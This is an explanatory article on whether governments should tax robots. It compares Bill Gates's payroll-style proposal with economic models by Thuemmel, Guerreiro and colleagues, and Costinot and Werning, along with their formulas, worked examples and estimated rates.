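# Uwe Thuemmel on Taxing Robots, Compared with Other Economic Research on Automation Taxes

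## Why economists usually advise against taxing machines, and what could justify it

A robot tax is a proportional tax on the value of the robots that firms buy or hold. If the rate is negative, it is a subsidy. The dispute over machines replacing workers dates back at least to the nineteenth-century British textile workers who smashed the machines that had taken their jobs. It returned to public debate in February 2017, when Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates supported taxing robots. Uwe Thuemmel, an economist at the University of Zurich when the first version of his paper appeared, asked the narrower question of whether a government that already taxes income should also tax robots.

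Bill Gates proposed taxing robots in an interview published just after European Union lawmakers rejected a tax on robot owners (Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). His example was a factory worker who pays income tax and social security tax on $50,000 worth of work. If a robot takes over the job, governments collect neither tax, and Gates thought they should tax the robot "at a similar level". The money could pay people to care for the elderly or teach smaller classes. Gates was also willing to see automation spread more slowly, so that governments had time to learn which transition programs work.

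In August 2026 Gates repeated the proposal in a long essay and extended it to AI tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models. He also argued that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). A month later he proposed that governments define a unit of labor and charge the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a machine did the work, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026).

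Economists objected from the start. Pringle recalls that in 2017 Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, saw a risk of "protectionism against progress", while Robert Seamans of New York University warned that firms would invest less in robots and, where robots complement workers, also hire less. According to Tax Policy Center's *Would Bill Gates’s proposed robot tax help workers?*, Congress and the tax authority would have to separate labor-saving machines from labor-enhancing ones, which would be difficult in practice. Washing machines, for example, put launderers out of work but also helped millions of women take paid jobs. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that Gates concedes the tax is inefficient but argues that a society with so much innovation can accept some inefficiency to keep people employed.

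Four academic papers study the question with formal models. The first was *Should Robots be Taxed?* by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), which they revised in January 2018 and published in a journal in 2022. Thuemmel worked independently around the same time on *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2023. Costinot and Werning first circulated *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* in 2018, revised it in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023. The fourth is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo.

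None of them bases its case on lost revenue, as Gates did in 2017. In the model in Guerreiro and colleagues' January 2018 draft, a fully automated economy collects no tax from routine workers, the people whose tasks robots can take over, and they still find no reason to tax robots there. A government that needs money has to tax something, but the need alone doesn't determine what it should tax. These models also leave out the broader value of work, which Gates later appealed to. Guerreiro and colleagues, like Costinot and Werning, describe people who dislike working hours and want the income, so a job's only value to them is its pay.

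### Two theorems against taxing machines

Economists' resistance to taxing machines goes back to a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. They showed that a government should preserve production efficiency even while it taxes people to raise revenue and to redistribute. Production efficiency means that taxes do not distort how firms combine their inputs, so nobody could raise output by rearranging them.

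Households care about what they pay for goods and what they take home for their work, and a government can change both directly by taxing purchases and wages. Households don't consume industrial robots, so a robot tax can affect them only through the same prices and wages, and it also pushes firms into a costlier method of production. The usual argument therefore concludes that the government does better to let firms produce as much as they can and then tax purchases and wages.

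The theorem requires that the government be able to tax every input and every output at its own rate, which is a demanding condition. For robots, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out, this means one tax schedule for routine workers and another for everybody else. Costinot and Werning note that lump-sum transfers, which are payments that do not vary with anything the recipient does, would work equally well. The theorem also requires that there be no untaxed profits. Both papers meet this condition because they assume constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), so competition drives profits to zero.

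Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz added a second result in 1976, about taxes on particular goods. Suppose the government can set a nonlinear income tax, whose marginal rate can vary with income, and the hours people work do not affect how they would divide a given budget among goods, a property economists call weak separability. People with the same after-tax income then buy the same goods, even if their talents differ. A special tax on one good therefore achieves no redistribution that the income tax could not. Thuemmel combines the two theorems to conclude that, with enough tax instruments, redistribution should distort neither what people buy nor how firms produce.

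The 1976 result extends to machines only if we also assume that workers of different productivity are perfect substitutes. Guerreiro and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work by Hisahiro Naito and Bas Jacobs. If an hour of an engineer's work always replaces exactly two hours of an operator's, the engineer earns exactly twice the operator's wage, regardless of how many robots there are.

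Tax authorities observe people's earnings but not their ability, and Thuemmel considers it realistic to assume that income tax cannot depend on occupation. A single tax schedule for everyone rules out the separate rates that Diamond and Mirrlees relied on. The assumption of perfect substitution also fails, because robots replace some workers and make others more productive. The argument for a robot tax requires both assumptions to fail. Costinot and Werning show that if robots changed all wages by the same percentage, the best robot tax would be zero even under a single income tax schedule.

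Thuemmel cites a parallel from outside the robot debate, a 2014 study by Florian Scheuer on taxing workers and entrepreneurs. Scheuer found that a government should distort production when it taxes wages and profits under the same schedule, but that the reason for the distortion disappears if it taxes profits under a separate one.

### The redistributive case

A hypothetical example shows how having one tax schedule for everyone can give a government a reason to tax robots. Suppose an engineer and a machine operator can each work up to 40 hours a week and each value an hour of free time at $10. The government wants to raise the operator's after-tax income as much as possible, but it can observe only weekly earnings.

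Before robots arrive, the engineer earns $45 an hour and the operator earns $22.50, or $900 for a 40-hour week. The engineer could earn the same $900 in 20 hours. The tax office could not then tell the engineer from an operator, so the engineer would get the same support as operators, plus 20 extra hours of leisure worth $200. The tax system therefore has to leave a full-time engineer with at least $200 a week more than the operator. If it leaves less, the engineer cuts back to 20 hours and no longer pays the taxes that fund redistribution. The requirement that a higher earner must not gain by working less and being treated as a lower earner is called the incentive constraint.

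Now robots take over some of the operator's tasks and make the engineer more productive. The engineer's wage becomes $50 an hour and the operator's becomes $20. The engineer can match the operator's pay by working only 16 hours, which leaves 24 hours of extra leisure, so the after-tax gap can no longer fall below $240. Total income is higher than before, but the government can't distribute it as evenly.

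A robot tax changes the wages themselves. Suppose it leads firms to use fewer robots, and the engineer's wage falls to $48 while the operator's recovers to $21.60. The engineer now needs 18 hours to imitate the operator, and the smallest possible gap shrinks to $220. Combined weekly wages fall by $16, but the government collects only $14 from the tax. The other $2 is the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees wanted to avoid.

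| | Before robots | Robots, no tax | Robots, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's hourly wage | $45.00 | $50.00 | $48.00 |
| Operator's hourly wage | $22.50 | $20.00 | $21.60 |
| Hours the engineer needs to match the operator's pay | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Smallest possible after-tax gap, per week | $200 | $240 | $220 |
| Wages plus robot-tax revenue, per week | $2,700 | $2,800 | $2,798 |
| Operator's highest after-tax income | $1,250 | $1,280 | $1,289 |
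| Engineer's after-tax income | $1,450 | $1,520 | $1,509 |

The operator gains $9 a week, because the wage gap narrows, and the engineer loses $11. The $14 of revenue only makes up for most of the fall in wages, which is very different from Gates's idea of taxing a robot as much as the worker it replaced. Economists call this narrowing of pre-tax wage gaps wage compression, and here the tax causes it by changing how many robots firms use. Costinot and Werning also call it predistribution, since it affects wages before the income tax does.

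Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the government's values. A government that valued a dollar equally no matter who received it would not tax robots. The robot tax would also be unnecessary if the tax office could observe workers' occupations. It would keep the full $2,800 and divide it as it liked, because an engineer could no longer avoid a tax on engineers by working less.

A government that wants to redistribute may accept the waste a robot tax causes because a very small tax causes almost none. At a very low rate, firms give up only the robots that were barely worth buying. As the rate rises, the loss grows roughly with the square of the rate, while the effect on wages grows roughly in proportion to it. Similarly, in Costinot and Werning's condition for an optimal tax, the production loss is the tax rate multiplied by the change in robot use, so it vanishes at a rate of zero.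 The best rate may still be tiny or even negative. If robots narrowed the wage gap that matters, the same reasoning would lead to a subsidy. Thuemmel takes this possibility seriously because his model has three occupations and therefore two wage gaps, which robots can push in opposite directions.

### The corrective case

Even a government that does not want to redistribute income could have reason to tax machines if existing taxes or labor market failures already make firms automate too much.

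Payroll tax is a simple example. US employees generally pay 7.65% of their wages and employers match it, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). On a wage of $100, the employer spends $107.65 and the worker keeps $92.35 before income tax. Suppose the worker would accept no less than that, and a robot could do the same work for $105. The firm buys the robot, even though the worker would have done the job at a real cost of $92.35. A 3% robot tax would raise the robot's cost to $108.15, so the firm would hire the worker instead. The tax prevents waste in this case, unlike in the economy with the engineer and operator, where it created some.

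Gates's argument of August 2026 belongs to this case, though his stress on the write-off is a little misleading. Firms deduct wages from their taxable profits too, so deducting a robot's cost at once treats it the same way. The robot's tax advantage comes from the payroll tax. A labor-market failure can also favor robots. If bargaining or a wage floor holds pay above what jobless people would accept, the wage that employers compare with the robot's cost overstates what society gives up when somebody works.

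Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo make a corrective argument of this kind, based on the gap between US taxes on labor and on capital. The other three papers build mainly on the redistributive case. The two arguments need different evidence because the redistributive one depends on how robots change relative wages, while the corrective one depends on how far taxes and labor-market failures distort the price of labor relative to that of machines. A lower payroll tax could eliminate the corrective reason for taxing robots, but the redistributive reason can remain even when the government has set its income tax as well as it can, as long as everyone faces the same tax schedule.

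### What the rate applies to

The papers' tax rates are hard to compare directly, because the amount a 5% tax collects depends on what is taxed. A 5% tax on the purchase of a $100,000 robot collects $5,000, once. If the robot loses $10,000 in value each year for ten years, a 5% annual tax on the stock of robots, charged on their value at the start of each year, collects $27,500 from it over its life. If the robot earns 8% a year on that value, after subtracting depreciation, a 5% tax on those earnings collects $2,200 in total.

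Gates's payroll version taxes another base, the value of the work done. If the robot did $50,000 worth of work a year, the figure from the 2017 interview, and both halves of the payroll tax applied, it would owe $7,650 a year. Over ten years, the tax would total $76,500, more than three quarters of the purchase price.

The academic proposals differ in the same way. In the January 2018 draft by Guerreiro and colleagues, the tax falls on robots that firms buy as intermediate goods. Production uses these up, so the model has no lasting stock to tax. In Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft, the tax falls on the value of robots as they pass from their makers to the firms that use them. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo measure taxes as a share of the return to capital, and their automation tax is an extra tax on capital in tasks that labor could also do.

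Comparing the taxes fairly requires first working out how much each adds to a firm's yearly cost of using a robot. If interest and wear together cost 15% of the robot's price each year, a 5% purchase tax raises that yearly cost by 5%, while a 5% annual tax on the robot's value raises it by a third.

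## Thuemmel's model: why robots may deserve a tax or a subsidy

The engineer and the operator have only one wage gap, so a tax that narrows it always helps the government redistribute. Real economies have several wage gaps. In his 2018 working paper, Thuemmel sorts workers into three occupations. Manual workers clean, cook, guard buildings and care for people. Routine workers operate machines, build and repair things, sell goods and do office work. Cognitive workers are managers, professionals and technicians. In his US data for 1993, average hourly pay in 2016 dollars was $11.89 for manual workers, $16.91 for routine workers and $25.36 for cognitive workers.

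Robots replace routine workers, who are in the middle of the pay scale, and lower their pay relative to the other two groups. More robots therefore widen the pay gap between managers and machine operators but narrow the gap between machine operators and cleaners. A robot tax narrows the first gap and widens the second.

The income tax now has to satisfy two incentive constraints, one that keeps managers from imitating operators and one that keeps operators from imitating cleaners. A robot tax loosens the first, as it did for the engineer, so the government can take more from managers. But it tightens the second, because operators can then match a cleaner's pay in fewer hours, which makes it harder for the government to support cleaners. In theory, either effect could be larger, so the best policy could be a tax or a subsidy.

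### The formula

In the model, each robot costs q to make and firms pay (1 + τ)q for it, where τ is the tax rate. Thuemmel keeps the rate the same for all firms because, if it rose with the number of robots, companies would split themselves up to pay the lowest rate. He first assumes that nobody can change occupation, and finds that the best tax satisfies

τqB = ε(C/R)·I(CR) − ε(M/R)·I(RM)

B is the number of robots, so the left side is the revenue from the tax. ε(C/R) is the percentage by which cognitive wages rise relative to routine wages when the number of robots grows by 1%. ε(M/R) is the same figure for manual wages relative to routine wages. Both are positive, because robots hurt routine workers most.

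The other two terms, which he calls incentive effects, measure how much each wage gap matters for redistribution:

I(CR) = f(C) · (1 − ψ(C)) · [ℓ(R) · w(R)/w(C)]^(1 + 1/e)

I(RM) = f(M) · (ψ(M) − 1) · [ℓ(M) · w(M)/w(R)]^(1 + 1/e)

Here f is a group's share of the population, w its wage and ℓ the hours its members work. The welfare weight ψ is the value the government places on an extra dollar for a member of the group, and it averages 1 across the population. The labor-supply elasticity e is the percentage increase in hours worked when the after-tax wage rises by 1%.

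The product f(C)·(1 − ψ(C)) measures how much the government values taking a dollar from every cognitive worker and dividing the money equally among everyone. The square brackets contain the hours a cognitive worker needs to match a routine worker's pay. Raised to its exponent, the bracketed term measures how much effort a cognitive worker who might imitate a routine worker saves when the wage gap widens by 1%. I(RM) measures the same effect for routine workers who might imitate manual workers.

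The formula balances output against redistribution. Firms stop buying robots when the last one adds (1 + τ)q to output, even though making another would cost the economy only q. So the left side is the output the economy gives up by having slightly too few robots, and the right side is the net harm that slightly more robots would do to redistribution. The government should tax robots if they harm redistribution at the top of the wage distribution more than they help it at the bottom, and subsidize them if they harm it less.

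If all workers are either routine or non-routine, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the second term vanishes and the tax is always positive. Thuemmel objects that two groups are too few, because the lowest-paid people often do manual work that is hard to automate.

A robot tax is more likely to be optimal than a subsidy when there are many cognitive workers and few manual ones. It is also more likely when managers earn only slightly more per hour than operators. A manager then has to work almost as many hours as an operator to earn the same income, and people value a reduction in effort more when they work long hours. If taxes didn't affect how many hours people work, the best robot tax would be zero, because the income tax could redistribute without discouraging work.

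### An illustrative calculation

The sign of the tax can depend on fairly small differences in how much the government cares about each group. Suppose cognitive workers are 30% of the population and manual workers 11%. Everyone's hours are set to one, routine workers earn 0.7 times the cognitive wage, and manual workers earn 0.8 times the routine wage. The labor-supply elasticity is 0.3, which makes the exponent 4.33. The wage elasticities are 0.17 at the top and 0.15 at the bottom, as in Thuemmel's 2018 model of the US economy. The welfare weights and wage ratios are hypothetical.

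If the government gives cognitive workers a weight of 0.8, I(CR) is 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.7^4.33, or about 0.0128. Multiplying by 0.17 gives 0.00217 for the top of the wage distribution. The result for the bottom depends on the weight the government gives manual workers.

| | Manual weight 1.4 | Manual weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied weight on routine workers | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Top term, ε(C/R)·I(CR) | 0.00217 | 0.00217 |
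| Bottom term, ε(M/R)·I(RM) | 0.00251 | 0.00125 |
| Difference, τqB | −0.00034 | 0.00092 |
| Best policy | Small subsidy | Tax |

With wage ratios of 0.7 and 0.8, the robot tax becomes a subsidy when the government's weight on manual workers rises above about 1.35. The average wages in the 1993 data give ratios of 0.67 and 0.70, which raise the threshold to about 1.49. A weight of 1.4 would then mean a small tax instead of a subsidy.

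The calculation gives the sign of the tax but not its rate. To find the rate, we would have to divide by qB, the total value of robots.

### The 2018 estimate for the United States

For his estimate, Thuemmel uses a richer model in which each person has a different level of skill in each occupation and works in the one that pays them best. Wages overlap across occupations, so some machine operators earn more than some managers. If the tax raises pay for routine work, some cleaners and technicians move into it, and the extra supply of workers partly reverses the raise.

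Thuemmel fits the model to wages and employment in the 1993 Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. He takes the effect of robots from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2017), which estimated how an extra robot per thousand workers changed wages at different points of the wage distribution. He sets the government's preference for redistribution so that the average marginal income tax rate in the model is about 27%, close to the actual 28%.

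The model fits wages and employment shares well, but it badly overstates how strongly firms respond to robot prices. Between 1993 and 2005, the quality-adjusted price of robots fell by about 60%, while the number in use roughly tripled. If the price drop alone caused that growth, a 1% price cut raises robot use by 3.33%, compared with 18.41% in the model. The model also exaggerates how much robots increase inequality. Thuemmel could not correct both errors, because reducing one made the other worse.

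He computes the best tax twice.

| 2018 working paper | Occupations fixed | Workers can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal robot tax | 1.8% | 0.86% |
| Gain per person per year | $21.14 | $9.22 |
| Gain as a share of GDP | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The gains are what the robot tax adds after the government has set the best possible income tax. Thuemmel suggests reading the first column as the short run and the second as the medium run. The evidence on switching was mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign of it in the US, while a 2018 study of Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that many workers changed occupation but stayed with their employer.

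A robot tax also changes the best income tax slightly. Marginal rates rise at low and middle wages and fall at high ones. Lower rates at the top encourage cognitive workers to work more, and this larger labor supply holds down their hourly pay and further narrows the upper wage gap.

The model's poor fit makes the small gains more convincing. A robot tax can reduce wage inequality only if firms respond to it and robots affect wages, and the model overstates both effects. Thuemmel therefore treats his gains as upper bounds. The optimal rates are less certain. He thinks the exaggerated response to prices lowers the optimal rate, while the exaggerated effect on inequality raises it. He also had data only on changes in robot prices, so he had to estimate their level together with the model's other unknowns. Since the optimal rate depends on the total value of robots, an error in the estimated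 price level would carry over into the 1.8%.

### What happens as robots get cheaper

Thuemmel then lowers the price of robots in steps, by up to 40%. Robot use rises from less than one per thousand workers to more than 50. Routine workers' average pay eventually falls below what manual workers earned at the start. If people can switch occupations, routine jobs disappear.

In the 2018 model, the case for a robot tax weakens as inequality grows. The best tax rate falls from the start if workers can switch occupations, and rises slightly before falling if they can't. In both cases it ends up close to zero, and the gain from the tax never exceeds $25 per person per year.

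The optimal tax rate falls partly because the number of robots grows faster than their price falls, which increases their total value and lets a lower rate collect the same revenue. But the optimal amount of revenue also changes, first rising and then falling, so the benefit from compressing wages must also shrink once robots are cheap enough. The rate never quite reaches zero, because robots still raise cognitive wages more than manual wages after no routine jobs remain.

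### The 2023 journal version reverses the path

The journal version adds capital other than robots to the model. Thuemmel now finds that the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheaper. In 2018, he had found that the tax should be positive at the initial price and then fade.

The abstract does not explain the reversal, give any rates, or state how cheap robots must become before the subsidy turns into a tax. The 1.8% and 0.86% figures come from the 2018 model and should not be read as results of the published paper.

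One possible explanation comes from the 2018 formula, in which a subsidy is right when robots do more good by narrowing the lower wage gap than harm by widening the upper one. This may hold in the new model while robots are expensive and stop holding as they spread. But the 2018 formula includes no capital other than robots, and other machines also affect wages, so the reversal could have a different cause.

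According to the abstract, most of the gain from reforming the status-quo tax system comes from adjusting the income tax. Taxing robots at a different rate from other equipment adds almost nothing. This makes Thuemmel's 2018 worry about officials having to decide which machines count as robots more serious, because in the newer model the gain from that work is close to zero.

### Why Slavík and Yazici found a tax of almost 40%

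Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici make a similar argument in *Machines, Buildings, and Optimal Dynamic Taxes* (2014) but find a much higher optimal tax. They divide capital into equipment, which raises the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers, and structures such as buildings, which affect both groups' pay equally. Therefore, only a tax on equipment narrows the wage gap. For the US, they find an optimal tax on equipment of almost 40%, and large gains from taxing the two kinds of capital differently.

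Thuemmel gives three reasons for the difference. Slavík and Yazici start from the existing US tax system, whereas he adds a robot tax to an income tax that is already optimal. Their model has no group of low-paid workers whom the tax would hurt by widening the wage gap at the bottom. Their tax applies to the return on capital, while his applies to the value of the robots.

The last reason probably explains less than it seems to. Suppose a machine loses 7% of its value each year and its owner needs an 8% return after tax, so using it costs 15% of its price per year. With a 40% tax on the return, the owner would need 13.3% before tax, which raises the yearly cost by about a third, to 20.3%. A 1.8% tax charged every year on the machine's value would raise the same cost by 12%. If firms paid the 1.8% only once, when they bought the machine, the cost would rise by 1.8%. Slavík and Yazici's tax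 is therefore about three times as heavy as the 1.8% tax even if firms pay the latter every year.

The starting point probably matters more, at least for the gains. If the existing income tax redistributes badly, a tax on equipment can make up for some of its faults, so it appears very valuable. Thuemmel's 2023 version also starts from the status quo, but the government can reform the income tax as well, and that reform provides most of the gain. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Slavík and Yazici compare equipment with buildings, while Thuemmel compares robots with other equipment.

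### Thuemmel's verdict in 2019

In the 2018 paper, Thuemmel concluded that gains this small do not make a strong case for a robot tax. He added that firms might respond to one by moving abroad, which his model leaves out. The paper became the main chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Of Machines and Men*, which he defended in January 2019 under the spelling Thümmel. In the thesis abstract, he describes the best US robot tax as positive but its effect on welfare as negligible.

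Thuemmel does not recommend a robot tax, according to Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?* (2019), an announcement of his thesis defense. According to the introductory article in Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues' *The Taxation of Robots* (2019), he still described the benefit of such a tax in an article he wrote that year for a Barcelona research institute: when robots cost more, firms hire more routine workers at higher wages.

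*Tax on robots not particularly profitable*, an article in the Dutch engineering magazine De Ingenieur, reports a gain of about $20 per person per year from a 3.5–4% tax on robot purchases. That is close to the working paper's $21.14, although the tax rate is about twice as high. Thuemmel explains in the article that the gain is so small because productivity grows more slowly with fewer robots, so people who keep their jobs at first may later miss out on raises or be laid off anyway.

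## How large the tax should be and how long it should last

Thuemmel needed a full model of the US economy to calculate his rates, and the model could not match robot prices and wages at the same time. Costinot and Werning avoid the need for such a model by using a formula based on a few measurable quantities, which economists call sufficient statistics. The formula requires measurements of how robots change wages at each point of the wage distribution, but not knowledge of how a factory divides its tasks between robots and workers.

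In their September 2018 draft, the best tax on robots, as a share of their price, is

t = average over z of [ m(z) · E(z)/R · e/(1 + e) · g(z) ]

Here z is a position in the wage distribution, from the lowest-paid worker to the highest-paid. At that position, m(z) is the marginal income tax rate and E(z) is earnings. R is the amount firms spend on robots per worker, and e is the labor-supply elasticity. g(z) is the percentage by which the pay gap between neighboring positions widens when the number of robots grows by 1%.

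Unlike Thuemmel's formula, this one contains no welfare weights. Costinot and Werning eliminate them with a thought experiment in which the government raises the robot tax slightly and adjusts the income tax so that people at every position in the distribution are as well off as before. Only the government's budget can then change. If the government has money left over, the robot tax was too low, because the surplus could be used to make everybody better off.

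The surplus comes from extra work. The robot tax narrows pay gaps, which loosens the incentive constraints. The government can then get people to work more without widening the differences in well-being between them, and it collects income tax on what they earn. But firms also buy fewer robots, so the economy loses the output those robots would have produced. The best tax balances this loss against the gain from extra work.

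A higher marginal income tax rate raises the robot tax, because the government keeps more of the extra earnings. If the marginal rate were zero, the robot tax would be zero too. A higher labor-supply elasticity and a stronger effect of robots on pay gaps also raise it. Higher spending on robots lowers it, because the same effect on wages then amounts to less per dollar of robots.

### From 1% to 6.4%, depending on the draft

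Costinot and Werning take the wage effects from *Robots and Jobs*, which Thuemmel also used, so the two estimates are not independent. On average, a 1% increase in robots widens the pay gap between neighboring tenths of the US wage distribution by only about 0.005%. Total labor earnings are 245 times what firms spend on robots. Costinot and Werning apply the same method to Chinese imports.

| Draft and assumption | Robot tax | Tax on Chinese imports |
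|---|---|---|
| 2018, labor-supply elasticity 0.1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 2018, elasticity 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 2018, elasticity 0.5 | 3.7% | 0.11% |
| 2022, elasticity 0.5 (baseline) | 4.28% | 0.07% |
| 2022, effective instead of statutory income tax rates | 3.83% | 0.12% |
| 2022, higher income makes people work less | 6.42% | 0.10% |

The range of 1% to 3.7% in the 2018 draft comes entirely from uncertainty about how strongly working hours respond to pay (the elasticity of labor supply). The range in the April 2022 draft, about 3.8% to 6.4%, is much higher mainly because Costinot and Werning set this elasticity at 0.5 throughout. With an elasticity of 0.1, the 2022 baseline would give a tax of about 1.2%.

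The older range is still better known. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article about the journal version, reports a tax of 1% to 3.7%, which matches the 2018 draft but not the April 2022 draft. Both ranges are far below what many supporters of a robot tax have in mind. Werning told Dizikes that people who imagine a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

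Chinese imports affect pay gaps about as much as robots do on average, but the US spends roughly nine times as much on the imports. That difference in spending alone would make the best tariff about a ninth of the robot tax. In the 2018 draft, with an elasticity of 0.5, the tariff is about a thirty-fourth of the robot tax. Both calculations use the same tax rates, earnings and elasticity, so the rest of the difference must come from where in the wage distribution the effects fall.

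The weakest input to the formula is the evidence on how pay changes when the whole country adds robots. *Robots and Jobs* compares local labor markets that adopted robots at different speeds between 1990 and 2007, so it can miss effects that spread across the country. Costinot and Werning call this comparison a first proxy for the ideal experiment. The study also covers only industrial robots, at a time when the US had about one for every thousand workers.

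### Why the tax can fall as inequality grows

Costinot and Werning compare their tax to Pigouvian taxes, such as pollution taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others. The rate depends on the harm done by one more robot, and that harm can shrink even while the total harm grows.

Suppose firms spend $5 billion a year on robots, and an extra 1%, or $50 million worth, widens pay gaps enough to cost the government $2 million. The best tax is then about 4%, because $2 million is 4% of $50 million. Later, robots are cheaper and firms spend $20 billion a year on them. An extra 1% now costs the government $4 million, but it also amounts to $200 million worth of robots, so the best tax is only 2%.

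In the example economy that Costinot and Werning analyze, each additional 1% increase in machines also changes relative wages less than the last. Marginal income tax rates rise with inequality, which by itself would raise the robot tax, but the other effects are stronger, so the best tax falls as automation spreads. Costinot and Werning prove this in their 2018 draft for a government that cares only about the poorest, and in their 2022 draft they extend it to governments that care less about redistribution. Both proofs assume that skilled workers use machines the most and that production takes a particular mathematical form, so the best tax might not fall in other economies.

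The 2018 draft also argues that technical progress is always welcome, even though it creates losers. If the price of a robot falls from $100,000 to $80,000, the government can add $20,000 to the tax. Firms still pay $100,000, so they buy as many robots as before and wages don't change. The government has an extra $20,000 per robot to hand out. There may be a better response, but because the government can choose this one, cheaper robots cannot make society worse off if it sets its taxes well.

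So a government has no distributional reason to discourage invention. MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019), an account of a seminar Werning gave, concludes that a modest tax on using the technology may be right, but a tax on developing it is not. The claim about progress was the first result listed in Costinot and Werning's August 2019 abstract, but the April 2022 draft leaves it out.

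### When the income tax is not optimal

Thuemmel points out that the formula gives the optimal tax only when policy is already optimal. Costinot and Werning accept that tax rates and wage responses may change as the government reforms its taxes. If the actual robot tax is below the formula's result, raising it slightly, together with the right change in the income tax, would still produce a surplus. But the 4.28% calculated from today's data may not be the rate at which the government should stop.

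The 2022 draft simulates a government that can't change its income tax, which is a flat 27%, in an economy where machines make up about 2% of output. A government that valued a dollar equally no matter who received it would subsidize machines by 11%, to undo some of the income tax's redistribution. A government that cared only about the poorest would tax machines at 126%. If the government could also choose its income tax, the best machine tax would stay between zero and 5.4%.

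The extreme rates achieve very little. The gains from taxing or subsidizing machines alone are orders of magnitude smaller than those from reforming the income tax as well. A very high optimal robot tax may therefore be a sign that the income tax needs fixing.

### A tax for workers who can no longer retrain

The formula doesn't account for workers aging or young people choosing what to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues add both in their December 2020 revision, which changes how long the tax should last.

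Production in their model consists of many tasks, each of which can be done by either a routine worker or a robot. Robots make the labor of non-routine workers more valuable. People choose an occupation before they start working and cannot switch later, and some find it harder than others to learn non-routine skills. They all work for 40 years and then spend 20 in retirement.

When Guerreiro and colleagues fit the model to US data for 1987 to 2017, they find that robots and routine workers are perfect substitutes. A routine worker's wage therefore equals the cost of having a robot do the same work, including the robot tax. A 5.1% tax raises routine wages by 5.1% and lowers non-routine wages by about as much.

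Because of the same link, each 1% fall in the cost of robots lowers routine wages by 1% and raises non-routine wages by about 1.1%. A progressive income tax reduces the effect, but in a simpler version of the model where nobody can change occupation, the gap in what the two groups consume still widens by about 1.7%. If US taxes stay as they are, routine wages eventually fall toward zero. More young people respond by learning non-routine skills, but older workers cannot switch.

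In the early drafts, from 2017 and 2018, the rule was simpler: robots should be taxed as long as automation is partial. The best rate was as high as 10% with a nonlinear income tax, and as high as 30% with a simpler income tax that pays everyone the same rebate. The second rate is probably higher because a less flexible income tax leaves more of the redistribution to the robot tax. The abstract by Guerreiro and colleagues from that period presents the rebate as a practical alternative, since the nonlinear tax would be hard to implement.

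By December 2020, Guerreiro and colleagues had changed their answer. Their new answer, given in the abstract of their 2022 journal article, is to tax robots only until the routine workers who can no longer change occupation have retired. Readers can easily come across the old answer because a Northwestern University page for the article still shows the earlier abstract.

The December 2020 revision gives these rates, which apply to robot purchases:

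| Optimal robot tax | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan starts in 2018 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Plan starts in 2018, robots get cheaper much faster | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Plan starts in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0 |

Guerreiro and colleagues calculate that existing US taxes on equipment amount to a robot tax of about 1.8%. Under their plan, the tax would be nearly three times that rate in the first decade but below it from 2038.

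### Why the rate reaches zero

Older workers cannot change occupation, so the government can help those in routine jobs without worrying about how this affects what they learn. The only limit on this help is the incentive constraint on non-routine workers, which a robot tax loosens, as it did in the example of the engineer.

Young people can still choose between routine and non-routine work. If the government treats routine workers too generously, fewer young people will make the effort to learn non-routine work, so it leaves non-routine workers in the new generations much better off than routine ones. In the first decade of the plan, 88% of young people choose non-routine work, compared with 71% under current taxes.

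The gap is then wide enough that a non-routine worker has nothing to gain from cutting hours to imitate a routine one, so there is no incentive constraint for the robot tax to loosen. The robot tax also isn't needed to make non-routine skills attractive, because the government can do this through the income tax. The robot tax would only lead firms to use too few robots, so the best rate is zero.

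The tax fades gradually because the older generations leave the workforce one decade at a time. By 2048, every worker has chosen an occupation after the plan began. Falling robot prices also help reduce the tax, since by then the government finds it better to encourage non-routine skills than to support routine workers directly.

Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the plan. A government that started in 1988 should stop taxing robots in 2018, while one that starts in 2018 should tax them at 5.1%, even though both face the same robot prices. The rates differ because the first government promised young people in 1988 that routine work would pay poorly. Once those people have chosen their occupations, a government is tempted to break the promise and help those who chose routine work. Every new government would have the same reason to start again, so a tax meant to last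 thirty years could become permanent.

The robot tax raises consumption by 0.21% on average beyond what the best income tax achieves. This is small, but the effects on particular groups are much larger. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, and older non-routine workers lose a similar amount.

### Retirement or falling prices

Guerreiro and colleagues and Costinot and Werning both describe a robot tax that shrinks over time, but they would have governments monitor different things. If the tax exists for workers who cannot retrain, a government can announce its end date in advance, based on those workers' ages and whether young people can learn other skills. When Guerreiro and colleagues remove the choice of skills from their model, the tax starts higher and approaches zero only in the very long run, as routine workers gradually stop working.

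If the tax shrinks because each additional robot affects wages less, it has no natural end date. The government would have to keep measuring how robots affect pay and adjusting the rate. New generations of workers could continue to lose from automation while the tax falls.

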